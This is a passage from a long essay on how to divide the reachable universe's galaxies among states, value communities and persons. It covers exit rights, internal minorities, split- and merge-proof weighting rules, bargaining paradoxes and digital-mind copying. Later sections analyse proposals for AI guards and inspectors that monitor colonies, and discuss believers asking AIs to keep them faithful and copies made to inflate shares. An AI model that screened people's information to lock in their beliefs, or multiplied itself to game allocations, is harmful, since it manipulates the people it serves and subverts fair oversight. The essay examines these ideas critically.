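For galaxies, the two Czechoslovak principles could work together. Settled galaxies would go to the people who live in them, and unsettled ones would be divided so that each side's total matched its share of the members. Suppose a group has 100 members and 100 galaxies, and 30 members who already live in 10 of the galaxies want to leave. They would keep those 10 and take 20 unsettled ones. If the settled galaxies didn't count toward their total, they would keep the 10 and also get 30 percent of the other 90, or 27, and end up with 37. Everyone would then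 rush to settle galaxies before a split.

In Czechoslovakia, the right to leave belonged to the republics. Their leaders agreed to separate without a referendum, and a Slovak who wanted to keep the federation had no way to do so. Individuals therefore need their own right to leave, even where regions can secede.

### How easy it is to leave each kind of unit

If persons hold the shares, they have nothing to leave until they pool them. A pooling contract can then set any terms for leaving, including the Hutterites'. The law could let people commit their shares for, say, 20 years, but not forever. That limit needn't ruin very long projects, because people who left would have no claim on galaxies the project had already used.

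A citizen can leave a state only if another state will let them in. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, but doesn't oblige any other country to admit them. Emigrants also don't take a share of public property with them. If states owned the galaxies, governments would therefore have a new reason to refuse migrants. A country of 10 million people with 25 million galaxies has 2.5 per person. If a million people arrive with nothing, that falls to about 2.3. If each brings 2.5 galaxies from their old country, nobody loses, and even unpopular refugees may become welcome. This would happen automatically if states' shares were based on population and regularly updated.

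If every state had an equal share, it isn't clear how much a person leaving one should take. A Tuvaluan who could take an equal part of Tuvalu's share would leave with about 10,900 galaxies, and many people would therefore try to become Tuvaluan briefly to claim that much. A treaty could limit leavers to the world average of 2.5 galaxies per person, but then each Tuvaluan who stayed would have an even larger share.

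To be free to leave, members of a value community need shares that move with their registration and somewhere else to register, such as a neutral trust or a community of one. If communities receive a guaranteed minimum on top of what their members bring, the extra should stay with the community when someone leaves. Otherwise people could join a community of 40 that holds 1,000 galaxies, take 25 each and return to their previous communities.

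### People born into a group

The best defence of harsh exit terms, that people agreed to them, doesn't apply to anyone born inside the community. Three of the people the Lakeside colony told to leave in the hog feeder dispute were young residents it had never baptized. They weren't members, had no vote, and under the colony's rules could stay only as long as they obeyed. Children born on a kibbutz generally had a right to stay, but they too got no share of the property if they left.

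The rules for leavers also have to cover children born too late to bring a share. If 100 adults with 70 galaxies have 40 children, an equal part is 0.7 galaxies if only adults count and 0.5 if everyone does, so the adults have an interest in not counting the children. Under the full-share rule, the children would get nothing.

It would be safer for a trustee to keep a child's share outside the community's pool, so that the young adult could then put it into the community or take it elsewhere. This works only if the child has a share, either from a reserve for later generations or from the parents. The choice should stay open well into adulthood, since most people who left a kibbutz did so between the ages of 20 and 40. A right to leave is of little use to someone whose upbringing has removed any wish to use it, and no rule about shares can fix that.

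A community might reply that it paid for the child's upbringing and deserves something back. The Soviet Union made this argument in 1972, when it began charging educated emigrants, most of them Jews, for the cost of their degrees. The fee could equal many years' wages. The government stopped collecting it the next year after American pressure. A small charge might be reasonable for education that adults chose. But children can't choose how much their parents spend on raising them, and charging them for it would leave those with generous parents owing more.

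### When there is nowhere to go

Distance can make an exit right useless even if the leaver takes a full share. The nearest star is about 4.2 light-years away, so someone who left at 25 and travelled at a tenth of the speed of light would arrive at 67. With present lifespans, nobody could move to another galaxy. Digital minds could travel as signals at the speed of light, but only if someone at the other end was willing to receive and run them.

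Even people who never age would eventually run out of places to go, because space keeps expanding. If D is the greatest distance that ships from Earth can reach at a given speed, settlers who have already travelled a distance d can go only D − d further at that speed. Those who have used up 90 percent of the range could still leave, but only for places within a sphere a tenth as wide as the one reachable from Earth, with a thousandth of its volume. At close to light speed, that smaller sphere contains about 20 million galaxies.

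Whether people can leave therefore depends partly on how space is divided. A dissenter in the middle of a solid block owned by one community may have no other community within reach, whereas mixing many communities' galaxies together usually puts an alternative next door. The scheme that sorts values into shells around Earth does badly here, because each shell puts similar communities side by side and hides the more exotic ones from view. But mixing would also put people closer to neighbours whose way of life they hate, and it would become less useful over time, because the expansion of the universe will eventually cut the galaxy groups off from one another. Ord calculates that, for ships travelling at 2 percent of light speed, our own group will be cut off in about 80 billion years.

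Settlers couldn't rely on Earth to rule on a dispute about leaving, because they might not have time to send an appeal and receive an answer. According to *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, the fraction of the settled volume where this exchange is possible is 1/(1 + 2v)³, where v is again the expansion speed as a fraction of light speed. As v approaches 1, the fraction falls to 1/27, or about 4 percent. A colony 230 million light-years away would have time for about 70 messages, but each would take hundreds of millions of years to arrive.

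So people have to make the most important choice before they depart. They could pick a community while still in the solar system, with a trial period and accurate information about the alternatives, and attach their share to it only when they board. Their descendants would not get this choice. To let them leave, each community's charter could set aside a tenth of the star systems in every galaxy it settles. In a galaxy with 100 billion stars, that is 10 billion systems, enough to give one each to a million leavers a century for a million years.

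The reserve would need a guardian on site to stop the majority from settling it in the meantime, perhaps an AI like the one Forethought proposes for every probe. The charter would also have to oblige the community to provide transport for leavers. A ship has to reach about 0.2 percent of light speed to escape the Milky Way from the Sun's position, and even a short trip between stars takes equipment that one dissenter is unlikely to own.

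## Protecting minorities inside the group that holds the share

Dissenters who can't afford to leave, or have nowhere to go, must live with whatever their group decides. That is why view Z, which 180 of the 1,000 people in the worked example supported, got no galaxies when the largest group in each state decided for everyone.

### Dividing the share inside each group

The number of galaxies Z gets depends on where its supporters live as well as on how many there are. Suppose 16 of them move from A to C while 16 supporters of Y move the other way. Z then has 46 supporters in C, against 44 for Y and 10 for X, and takes all 100 of C's galaxies, although nobody has changed their mind. A government that could redraw borders or choose who settles where could do this on purpose, much as American politicians do when they draw election districts.

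The remedy is to divide each state's galaxies among the views in proportion to its residents' support. Let G be the number of galaxies and N the number of people. State s has Nₛ residents, and nₛᵥ of them support view v. If states get shares by population, then

galaxies for view v = Σₛ G(Nₛ/N)(nₛᵥ/Nₛ) = G(nᵥ/N)

where nᵥ is the number of people everywhere who support v. The size of each state cancels out, so borders make no difference. Z gets 120 galaxies from A, 30 from B and 30 from C. That adds up to 180, the same as under personal shares. With equal shares for states, Nₛ no longer cancels, and people in small states count for more.

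Governments may refuse to give up that much control. As a compromise, they could divide a fraction f of their galaxies proportionally and let the majority decide the rest. X would then get 600 − 140f galaxies, Y would get 400 − 40f and Z would get 180f. If f is one half, X gets 530, Y gets 380 and Z gets 90. Even a small f would greatly benefit a minority with saturating values, but Z's supporters have linear values, so with f at one half they lose half of what they would get under full division.

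Depending on the details, Z could again get nothing. This could happen if each option needs a minimum level of support. Turkey elected its parliament proportionally in 2002 but gave no seats to parties with less than 10 percent of the national vote. Only two parties passed, and about 45 percent of votes went to parties that won no seats. Z could also get nothing if the ballot offers only X and Y, because supporters of Z would have to pick one of them or abstain. Letting each person write their own instructions for their part of the share would be safer.

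A group could also claim a share for all its people and then exclude some of them when dividing it. The US Constitution once counted three fifths of a state's enslaved people toward its seats in the House of Representatives, although they couldn't vote. If state A claimed 600 galaxies for 600 residents and then stripped the supporters of Z of citizenship, X's part would rise from 360 to 450 and Y's from 120 to 150. A treaty should therefore require groups to use the same register of people to claim a share and to divide it.

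Some decisions can't be divided. People who live together need one criminal law, so a dissenter who controls a distant galaxy may still have to obey the majority at home.

### How much a group may demand of its members

Political philosophers have argued about this mostly in connection with religious and ethnic minorities. In *Internal Minorities and their Rights* (1994), the legal philosopher Leslie Green argued that people who want to protect minority groups from the majority should also protect dissenters within those groups, who are a minority both in the wider society and in their own community. Green doubted that a right to leave protects these dissenters enough, because people who leave the religion or culture they grew up in can lose their family, their friends and their sense of who they are.

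The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism* (2010) lists religious dissenters, sexual minorities, women and children among those at risk. It also notes that, to strengthen their group's claims, leaders may exaggerate how united it is. Leaders bargaining for galaxies would be tempted to do the same, which is a good reason to ask members directly, and in secret, what they want.

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin, in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, a 2001 talk that shares its title with her 1999 essay, describes how group rights can leave women worse off. In India, a successful lawyer divorced his wife after 40 years of marriage and five children. The Supreme Court ordered him to support her. Many Muslims objected to the court interpreting their religious law, and in 1986 parliament passed an act to overturn the judgment. (The court softened the act in 2001,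 when it ruled that a husband must make fair provision for his former wife's future soon after the divorce.)

Okin borrows the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that the terms on which people can leave affect how much power they have if they stay. Under the Orthodox law that governs Jewish divorce in Israel, a wife can't remarry until her husband gives her a bill of divorce, and some husbands demand payment for it. A husband who can withhold the bill is likely to get his way more often, even if the couple never divorces. By the same logic, a fair exit right would help even members who never use it, since a majority has more reason to listen to people who could take their galaxies elsewhere.

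In *Varied Moral World*, Parekh says Okin also thought that sexist cultures teach women to accept a low status. Proportional division can't fix this, because a woman who has learned that her wishes don't matter may vote as her husband wants even in a secret ballot.

Will Kymlicka, a liberal defender of minority rights, distinguishes two kinds of claim that a group can make. He accepts external protections, which limit what outsiders can do to the group, such as a treaty that stops neighbours from seizing a community's galaxies. He rejects internal restrictions, which limit what the group's own members can do, such as a charter that takes away a member's share for changing religion.

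But title to a galaxy both keeps outsiders away and gives whoever runs the community control over every member's home and energy supply. Kymlicka's distinction between protecting a group from outsiders and restricting its members therefore works better for judging how a group uses its title than for deciding whether to grant it.

Kukathas thinks freedom to leave is enough protection for people in the illiberal groups he would tolerate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he accepts the harsh results, including communities that leave children illiterate, arrange marriages, refuse medical care and inflict cruel punishments. He argues that having a lot to lose by leaving may affect someone's choice but doesn't make them less free to choose. He also fears that a state with the power to reform every group could become a worse oppressor than any of them.

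That fear deserves a lot of weight if the state could last for billions of years. Kukathas's claim about cost is less convincing, and it doesn't help someone who has no ship. He himself says that people are free to leave only if a wider society will take them in.

### Two American cases

Julia Martinez belonged to the Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American community in New Mexico, and married a Navajo man. A 1939 ordinance gave membership to the children of men who married outsiders but not to the children of women who did. Her children grew up in the pueblo but couldn't vote there or inherit her home, and they had no right to stay after she died. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled that federal law didn't let her sue the pueblo in federal court over the ordinance.

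The pueblo's immunity from such lawsuits was an external protection, and it left an internal restriction in place. A lower court that had sided with Martinez found that the pueblo's council adopted the restriction partly because it feared a growing population would shrink each member's part of the common property. A community with a fixed number of galaxies would have the same motive to exclude people.

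Freedom to leave doesn't answer Martinez's complaint. Her family wanted to stay in the group as equals, and a right to leave doesn't help with that, except perhaps by giving them some bargaining power.

There was still a serious argument for keeping federal judges out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeff Spinner-Halev thinks a state that has oppressed a group should be slow to force changes on it, except to prevent serious physical harm. The United States had taken land from Native peoples and suppressed their customs for generations. A value community founded last year would have no such history, so this argument wouldn't protect its membership rules.

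*Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) concerned the schooling of children who might later want to leave the Amish community. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Three Amish fathers took their 14- and 15-year-olds out after eighth grade, and a local court fined each father $5. The Supreme Court sided with the fathers on grounds of religious freedom. It reasoned that another year or two of school would add little to the practical training the children got at home, and could undermine their faith.

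Justice Douglas dissented in part, because only one of the children had testified about what she wanted. He pointed out that a child might want to be a pianist or an astronaut. Kukathas's approach supports the fathers, but his case for relying on members' freedom to leave is weakest here, since a teenager with little schooling knows less about the alternatives and has fewer skills for earning a living elsewhere.

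### Rules that no group may break

One response is to let groups govern themselves within a few universal limits. Commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement report that *AI 2040* would ban slavery and torture in every galaxy, whoever owned it.

International law already forbids torture and slavery without exception, but its definitions would leave gaps. The UN's 1984 convention on torture covers only acts that a public official carries out, instigates or tolerates, so it would not apply to a private owner who tortures digital minds. The 1926 convention on slavery covers anyone over whom another person exercises the powers of ownership. That would include a digital mind whose maker can sell or delete it, if the mind counts as a person.

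According to the scenario's supplement on space governance, even advanced AI might need considerable reflection to set the exact limits. For example, someone would have to decide which experiences count as bad, and whether to allow a painful experience that a very good life requires. One commenter asked why, if AIs can answer such questions, the delegates don't have them work out the rest of moral philosophy before negotiating the treaty. The co-author who favoured handing most such questions to AIs conceded that AIs might not become that good at philosophy by default, and wished the team had thought about this more carefully.

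Another commenter objected that these two bans are far from enough. The bans would not have helped Martinez's children or the Amish teenagers. Protecting those children would require rules on equal membership and education, and people agree much less about such rules than about the bans.

The history of women's rights treaties shows how a longer list might fail. Okin notes that several countries, including India, Israel and Morocco, have refused to be fully bound by the article on equality in marriage in the UN convention on discrimination against women. Most of them cited religious law. She found no comparable exemptions from the 1965 convention on racial discrimination. A cosmic treaty that allowed such exemptions would probably protect women least. A treaty without them might get fewer signatures, so drafters who wanted to bind everyone would have to keep the list short.

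### A guard on every probe

Even a short list needs someone to enforce it far from Earth. The guard that Forethought proposes for every probe could do this. Forethought calls it a nightwatchman, after an old name for the minimal state that Nozick defended, and the scheme would work like this:

1. Launches from the solar system may have to wait until people have agreed on the nightwatchman's design and rules. Very slow probes, or ones that can't copy themselves, could perhaps go without a guard, but nobody yet knows where to draw the line, and a guard sent later might never catch up.
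2. To stay more powerful than the colony, the nightwatchman may have to monitor heavy industry and make sure that any new superintelligence either shares its goals or can't interfere.
3. Besides stopping probes that don't carry a copy of itself, it blocks launches that waste resources in a race for territory.
4. It prevents colonists from seizing other people's property, destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. It, or a delegate it trusts, audits how they use computers and other resources.
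5. People in different star systems can ask it to enforce their agreements. Someone on Earth could then trade with someone in Andromeda without waiting millions of years to learn whether the other side had cheated.
6. It might also collect taxes and spend them on public goods.
7. It accepts new rules from legitimate authorities. Everyone might vote for a new ban, for example, or scientists might discover a new way to destroy the universe and warn every nightwatchman.

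The last step has a physical limit, since the most distant settlements will eventually be unable to receive messages from the centre. It could also bring back the problem that left Z with nothing. Supporters of X and Y make up 82 percent of the total, so if a majority were enough to add a ban, they could outlaw whatever Z's supporters want to do, even in galaxies Z's supporters own. Requiring near-unanimity would protect Z but make bad rules hard to repeal.

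Forethought's worry about lock-in applies to the same choice. Rules that are too broad and too hard to change could end moral progress, but rogue groups will find loopholes in rules that are too narrow and rewrite rules that are too easy to change.

The guards would also have to be extraordinarily reliable. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across every colony and the whole future, to be well below one. With 10²² star systems, even a failure rate of one in 10²⁰ would mean about 100 failures. A single failure could be enough to destroy everything in a region that expands at the speed of light, if someone could make the vacuum of space decay. Forethought cites an estimate of about 25 percent that it is possible to trigger this decay deliberately.

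Using several designs would make it less likely that every guard is flawed, but more likely that at least one design is. Suppose each design independently has a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw. If all guards share one design, there is a 1 percent chance that they are all flawed. With ten designs, that chance falls to one in 10²⁰, but the chance that at least one design is flawed rises to nearly 10 percent. So a single design is safer against disasters that spread, such as vacuum decay, while several are safer against cruelty that stays inside a colony.

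The third objection is surveillance. Forethought thinks a nightwatchman may need to watch every large industrial site, and accepts that this would conflict with some people's ideas of freedom and privacy. It wants enforcement limited to very serious harms and colonists otherwise left free to govern themselves.

But such a limited guard would do little for internal minorities. A colony that imprisoned and tortured one dissident wouldn't be causing suffering on an astronomical scale. To enforce *AI 2040*'s ban on torture, the guard would have to find that one prisoner, which takes much closer surveillance than spotting a factory that builds probes. Giving individuals more protection would therefore require the guard to collect more information about everyone's private life.

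The guard's duty to protect property could work against dissenters. If a community owns a galaxy and a minority tries to take part of it, the guard would side with the community. The guard would stop the community from taking a dissenter's portion if each person owned their own.

Forethought suggests that the guards could switch themselves off once the universe's expansion has separated the galaxies, because a disaster in one galaxy could then no longer reach the others. Most lives might come after that point, so few people overall would live under surveillance. But Forethought concedes that this would leave suffering unchecked. Minorities inside a group would lose the guards' protection at a time when nobody outside could help them.

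A reader of Forethought's post suggested learning more before anyone leaves the solar system. Governments could multiply everyone's resources by ten, see what goes wrong, and repeat, rather than hand out the universe all at once. By the reader's count, about seven more steps would bring each person to their share of the Sun's energy. This gradual approach would show how groups treat their members while outsiders can still step in, although some abuses might take generations to appear.

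### Using AI to preserve belief

A group can also retain its members without force, since believers could ask their AIs to keep them faithful. Wei Dai raised this point against a defender of live-and-let-live in the debate under the AI Futures Project's announcement.

The defender thought few people would do so, because it would take someone who was orthodox in religion, strategic about advanced AI, and wanted never to change. Such people would probably get only a small part of the universe. The defender expected them to find good and beautiful ways to live even if they stayed faithful for a billion years.

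Wei Dai replied that nobody would need to be strategic. As soon as AI assistants could do this well, some of the world's billions of believers would ask them to, and other believers would do the same to prove their devotion. The participant who had first objected to giving galaxies to fanatics agreed, since many fundamentalists already learn to avoid anything that might make them question their faith. The participant also doubted that leaving others alone usually works best, and cited what happened to Afghan women after American troops withdrew.

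Wei Dai's argument is the stronger one in this exchange. It requires only a few people to start the practice, and the defender didn't explain what would stop the practice from spreading. The argument applies equally to nationalists and to anyone else who is afraid of changing their mind. However, neither side had evidence about how many people would adopt the practice.

A small change in the share of children who keep their parents' beliefs would make a large difference over many generations. Roughly 85 percent of Amish children join the church as adults. If a faith kept 85 percent of its children in every generation and each family only replaced itself, about 0.15 percent of the founders' descendants would still belong after 40 generations, or roughly 1,000 years. (The Amish are growing because they have large families.) If it kept 99 percent, two thirds would still belong, and if it kept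 99.9 percent, 96 percent would. An AI tutor that screened everything a child read could plausibly raise the share who stay. If people also stopped dying of old age, the founders might remain in charge indefinitely.

The defender suggested a rule against permanent commitments by people who don't know what they are giving up, but admitted that brainwashing is harder to define than torture or slavery. Another proposal in the thread would have an AI warn people whenever they would certainly wish later that it had warned them. Many believers would refuse even this warning because they would see it as a temptation. Adults should probably be free to refuse, particularly if they control only their own shares.

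Children haven't chosen to belong to the group. An Amish teenager in 1972 could at least meet outsiders in the nearest town, but a child in a sealed colony might never meet any. A universal rule could give every child private access to an AI that their parents can't configure. Many parents would call this indoctrination by whoever built the AI, and they would be partly right, since someone has to decide what it tells a child who asks whether God exists.

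## Preventing gains from splitting, merging and copying

A group is more likely to keep its share if its members stay faithful. It could also try to get a larger share by splitting in two, merging with another group, copying its members, or lying about who they are and what they want. Whether these tactics work depends mostly on the weighting rule.

### Why weights have to follow membership

Suppose a treaty gives each group of n members a weight f(n) and divides the galaxies in proportion to these weights. A group of a + b members gains by splitting into groups of a and b if

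f(a) + f(b) > f(a + b)

and two groups of a and b members gain by merging if

f(a) + f(b) < f(a + b)

Let f(n) be the weight of a community with n members. To rule out gains from both splitting and merging, f(a + b) has to equal f(a) + f(b) for every a and b. Then f(2) = f(1) + f(1) = 2f(1), f(3) = f(2) + f(1) = 3f(1), and so on. f(n) is always n times f(1), so weights have to be proportional to membership.

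This proof covers only rules in which a group's weight depends solely on its own size. Economists have proved nearly the same result for a far wider class of rules in work on claims problems, such as dividing a bankrupt firm's remaining assets among its creditors. Barry O'Neill published the first such proof in 1982, and Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2007) used weaker assumptions in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*. If there are at least three possible claimants, proportional division is the only rule that distributes exactly the whole amount, gives nobody a negative amount, and never lets two claimants gain by merging or one claimant gain by splitting in two.

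That excludes some appealing rules. One gives every claimant the same amount, except that nobody gets more than they claim. In an example from Ju and colleagues, a firm owes three creditors 1, 3 and 3, and has 6 left. Under this rule, they get 1, 2.5 and 2.5. But if the second creditor first transfers one unit of claim to the first, the claims become 2, 2 and 3, and everyone gets 2. The first two creditors then have 4 between them instead of 3.5. Under proportional division, they would have about 3.43 between them with or without the transfer.

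Splitting requires the ability to create new claimants. Hervé Moulin showed in 1987 that if the list of claimants is fixed and they can only shift claims among themselves, equal division also prevents any group from gaining by doing so, as does any blend of equal and proportional division. A fixed list of states could therefore receive equal shares without giving any group of them a reason to swap citizens on paper. But if states can divide, a state could gain by splitting in two and collecting two shares.

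A treaty could base shares on more than headcount, for example by dividing 80 percent of the galaxies in proportion to membership and 20 percent in proportion to what each group paid toward exploration. A merged group has the combined members and payments of its parts, so nobody gains by merging or splitting.

The seabed formula that favours poor countries fails this test, because income per head doesn't add up in the same way. With the study's estimate of η = 1, a state's weight is its population divided by its income per head. Suppose half of a state's 100 people earn 1 and the other half earn 3. The average is 2, so the weight is 50. If the state splits into a rich half and a poor half, their weights are about 17 and 50, so the total rises by a third. Under the geometric mean, the method preferred in the study, even a split into two identical halves raises the total weight by 41 percent.

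### Rules that favour small groups

Giving each value community an equal share is the easiest rule to exploit. In the worked example, X has 460 supporters, Y has 360 and Z has 180. X's supporters would raise their total from 333 galaxies to 500 by splitting into two communities.

Y and Z would presumably respond by splitting too. If nothing stops them, everyone ends up in a community of one, and X, Y and Z get 460, 360 and 180. Giving shares directly to persons would produce the same result.

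A minimum size doesn't fix this. If a community needs at least 100 members, X can form four, Y three and Z one. Each of the eight communities then gets 125 galaxies, so X gets 500, Y gets 375 and Z gets 125. Z does worse than under personal shares because its other 80 members aren't enough for a second community. A minimum of 200 members would leave Z with nothing unless it merged with another group.

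Weighting groups by the square root of their population favours small groups, but less than giving every group an equal share. Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, proposed square-root weights in 1946 for votes in an international assembly. He reasoned that one person's vote is less likely to decide an election in a large country, and that these weights would roughly even out each citizen's influence. His argument is about voting on joint decisions and gives no reason to divide galaxies the same way. Negotiators might still like square-root weights as a compromise between equal shares for states and equal shares for persons.

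With these weights, X would get 398 galaxies and Z 249. But if X split into two communities of 230, the two together would get 484, more than X would get under personal shares, and Z would fall to 214. In general, a group that splits into k equal parts multiplies its total weight by √k. A guaranteed minimum for each community also rewards splitting.

Rules that favour large groups create the opposite incentive, to merge. If weights rose with the square of membership, Y and Z could raise their joint total from 434 galaxies to 579 by merging. They would only need to agree on a contract to divide the galaxies afterwards.

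States have tried to gain from splitting. When the United Nations was founded, the Soviet government asked for separate seats for all 16 of its republics. It settled for three seats, one for the Soviet Union and one each for Ukraine and Byelorussia, and kept them until the Soviet Union broke up. If every UN member had an equal share of the universe, the United States would have about 0.5 percent of it. If its 50 states all became members in its place, they would together have about 21 percent.

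Existing member states would never let a state gain shares by splitting, since each new member would reduce their own shares. This makes equal shares for states harder to exploit than equal shares for value communities, which anyone can found. A treaty could set up a similar body to approve new communities, but it would have to decide whether two communities that both support X are really different, and their founders could always find some point of doctrine to disagree about.

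### When groups bargain instead of using a formula

John Harsanyi, a founder of modern game theory, found in 1977 that a larger group can be a weaker negotiator, contrary to what people tend to expect. This result, known as the joint-bargaining paradox, follows from John Nash's standard theory of bargaining, in which the parties settle on the division that maximizes the product of their gains. A party's gain is what it gets beyond its disagreement point.

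Suppose three parties have to agree on how to divide one unit, and get nothing if they don't. They choose shares x, y and z to maximize xyz, with x + y + z = 1, so each gets a third. If the second and third parties merge and send one negotiator, there are only two bargainers, and each gets half. The merged parties then divide their half, so each gets a quarter, while the share of the party that stayed alone rises from a third to a half.

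The merged parties lose because each had a veto and they now share one. For the same reason, a party can gain by sending two delegations if the others accept both as separate parties.

In *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, Suchan Chae and Paul Heidhues (2001) analyzed this by treating a coalition as one player whose preferences combine those of its members. They found that forming a coalition doesn't benefit its members if an agreement needs everybody's consent. The finding doesn't depend much on their theory, because Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007) proved that several other theories of bargaining among coalitions lead to the same result for problems of this kind.

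Chae and Heidhues also found that a coalition can profit if some parties can reach a deal without the others. For example, if any two of the three parties could settle space without the third, Y and Z could commit to each other first, leave X out and take 500 galaxies each. A merger might also improve its members' disagreement point by making them better able to defend themselves or to launch probes on their own.

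When a formula divides the resources, the treaty sets each group's weight, f(n), and its drafters can make that weight proportional to n. In a negotiation, a group's weight depends instead on how many vetoes it has, what it could do without a deal, and who gets to make offers. In the example, Z does as well as X despite having 180 supporters to X's 460, because each sends one negotiator.

Changing the bargaining procedure can remove the paradox. In *The Harsanyi paradox and the 'right to talk' in bargaining among coalitions*, Juan Vidal-Puga lets all players keep the same chance of making a proposal after they join a coalition, and the paradox disappears in a known example. Suppose three parties are dividing one unit. If two of them merge but still make two thirds of the proposals, they get two thirds of the unit on average, or a third each, as before.

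A conference on space could similarly give each delegation rights to speak and make proposals in proportion to the number of people it represents. But it would then need a reliable count of those people, and the great powers might ignore any proposal they disliked.

### Copying

Proportional weights are split-proof and merge-proof only as long as the number of people is fixed. Suppose the 1,000 people in the example are digital minds, which anyone with enough computer hardware can copy quickly and cheaply. If each supporter of Z makes one copy, Z has 360 members out of 1,180. With equal personal shares, Z then rises from 180 galaxies to 305, while X falls from 460 to 390 and Y from 360 to 305.

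More generally, if a fraction z of the population makes k copies each, its share becomes

z(1 + k) / (1 + zk)

With nine copies each, Z gets 69 percent. With 1,000 copies each, it gets 99.5 percent.

If everybody makes one copy, the three views again hold 460, 360 and 180 galaxies, and each mind has half a galaxy instead of one. Nobody gains, but anyone who refused to copy would have lost out. The temptation would be strong in reality too, since one extra copy among 8 billion people brings in about 2.5 galaxies. At the rough price of $250 to $25,000 per galaxy, a copy would be worth making if it cost less than $625, and perhaps even if it cost as much as $62,500. Because the copy would only have to exist on the day of the count, people might create minds for that day and then delete them, which may be a worse wrong than stealing a few galaxies.

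States with shares based on population could race in the same way, but more slowly. If the 180 supporters of Z were a country whose population grew by 2 percent a year while everybody else's stayed the same, they would take a century to reach 61 percent of the total. Digital minds could reach that share as soon as each had made six or seven copies.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) describe what such growth would do to institutions that treat everyone equally. If digital minds have as strong a claim to a basic income as humans do, their numbers could soon exhaust any budget. An equal payment would fall below what a human needs to live, toward the much lower amount a digital mind needs. If governments instead paid out wherever a dollar did the most good, most of the money would go to the minds cheapest to run. If digital minds greatly outnumbered humans,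 they could also rewrite the rules of property under majority rule.

A small guaranteed share would have the same problem. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest that everybody should get at least a quadrillionth of the reachable universe. For 8 billion people, that comes to only eight millionths of the total. But if the number of claimants doubled every month, it would pass a quadrillion after 17 months, and the guaranteed shares would add up to more than the whole.

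Their comparison of three policies suggests a partial solution. The first gives everything to humans, the second gives everything to digital minds that are extremely good at turning resources into wellbeing, and the third gives 0.01 percent to humans and the rest to the digital minds. They argue that the third is nearly as good as the first by ordinary human standards, and nearly as good as the second for someone who wants as much wellbeing as possible. If the two pools were permanently separate, digital minds could copy themselves without taking anything from the 2 million galaxies in the human pool, but they could still race against one another for resources in their own pool.

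### Comparing the remedies

Drafters who want a single pool have at least three ways to stop people from gaining by copying.

| Remedy | Does an exact copy enlarge the group's total? | Does an altered copy or a child? | What the newcomer holds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Yes | Yes | A full share |
| Cut-off date, announced afterwards | No | No | Only what others give |
| Copies count as one holder | No | Yes, if different enough | A joint share with the original, or a full share if different enough |
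| Newcomers inherit from their creator's share | No | No | Part of the creator's share |

A cut-off date is the simplest rule, but it leaves everyone created later dependent on charity. It also protects only the size of the shares, so copies can still take over a group's decisions. In state A, 360 residents support X, 120 support Y and 120 support Z. If each supporter of Z makes three copies and every copy can vote, Z has 480 votes and can decide the use of all 600 galaxies, even though A's share hasn't changed.

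Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. The essay *personhood for digital minds is good* argues for letting digital minds own property, make contracts and be sued, but not vote for now. One reason it gives is that nobody yet has the tools to deal with "sybil attacks from copied minds", in which one party poses as many. Similarly, a digital mind could be allowed to buy or inherit galaxies without being counted when its group's share is set.

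The idea of counting copies as one holder came up in a debate about allocating space in stages. The critic who wants to ban sales also suggests, in *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, that people could allocate everything within 1,000 light-years now and each further shell of 1,000 light-years later, through a competition or a civic process. This would let people correct mistakes between rounds. One commenter objected that people would break the process by cloning themselves or by quickly producing offspring who shared their aims, perhaps in secret. The critic replied that clones could count as part of the same entity, and that forcing other offspring to share one's aims might violate their basic rights.

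The objection is serious for this scheme. Even the nearest large galaxy is 2.5 million light-years away, so almost all resources would be left for later rounds, and there would be millions of rounds in which to gain by copying.

Treating clones as one entity works for exact copies when they are first made, but they start to differ as soon as they have different experiences. After 1,000 years, they may have no more in common than siblings do. Wherever the law drew the line, people could design minds that differed just enough to count separately but held the same views on galaxies. The critic's point about rights wouldn't prevent this either, because a designer doesn't have to force views on a mind that is created with them.

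Giving a new mind part of its creator's share avoids the problem, because it doesn't matter how similar the two are. Someone's descendants and copies can never together hold more than that person's original share, however many there are. The same rule could apply to human parents, which makes it easier to defend against a charge of discrimination. If two people with 2.5 galaxies each give their child a third of their holdings, all three have about 1.7. Shulman and Bostrom hold that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. Their test for a restriction on digital minds is whether people would accept it for humans who could reproduce as fast. They imagine humans who could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste, and think societies would quickly limit this.

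At first, the newcomers wouldn't be poor either. Someone with 2.5 galaxies who made 999 copies and divided everything equally would leave each of the 1,000 with about 250 million stars. But after 37 doublings, starting from one person, each mind would have fewer than two stars. The law would also have to require creators to hand over a minimum amount, since otherwise they could keep everything. And someone who had sold their share or committed it to a community might have nothing to pass on.

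The main objection to inheritance is that it disadvantages people with many siblings. A reserve for later generations would reduce this disadvantage, but if every newcomer received a new share from it, people could again gain by copying themselves. The reserve could instead give each original holder one new share to pass on to a child or a copy.

Shulman and Bostrom also mention requiring anyone who wants to create a person to post a bond large enough to meet the newcomer's needs, or to obtain a permit under a quota. A bond would protect welfare budgets but would hardly deter people from making copies to gain more galaxies, because keeping a digital mind running could cost far less than its share was worth. A quota would limit such copying if somebody could enforce it.

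All these remedies require someone to know which minds exist and who created them. Bostrom and Shulman think society would need some way to monitor even private computers that could house minds. To protect privacy, they suggest using a digital mind as the inspector, which would look at everything, report only whether it had found a crime, and then erase its memory of the visit. Its code could be public so that anyone could check what it does. In other star systems, the guard that Forethought proposes for every probe could run such inspections, though this would require even closer surveillance than its other tasks.

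### Lying about values and membership

Giving people equal shares removes most reasons to lie about their values. A supporter of Z who registers with X gives one galaxy to a view they reject. The incentive to lie returns if the division depends on what people say they want or how strongly they say they want it.

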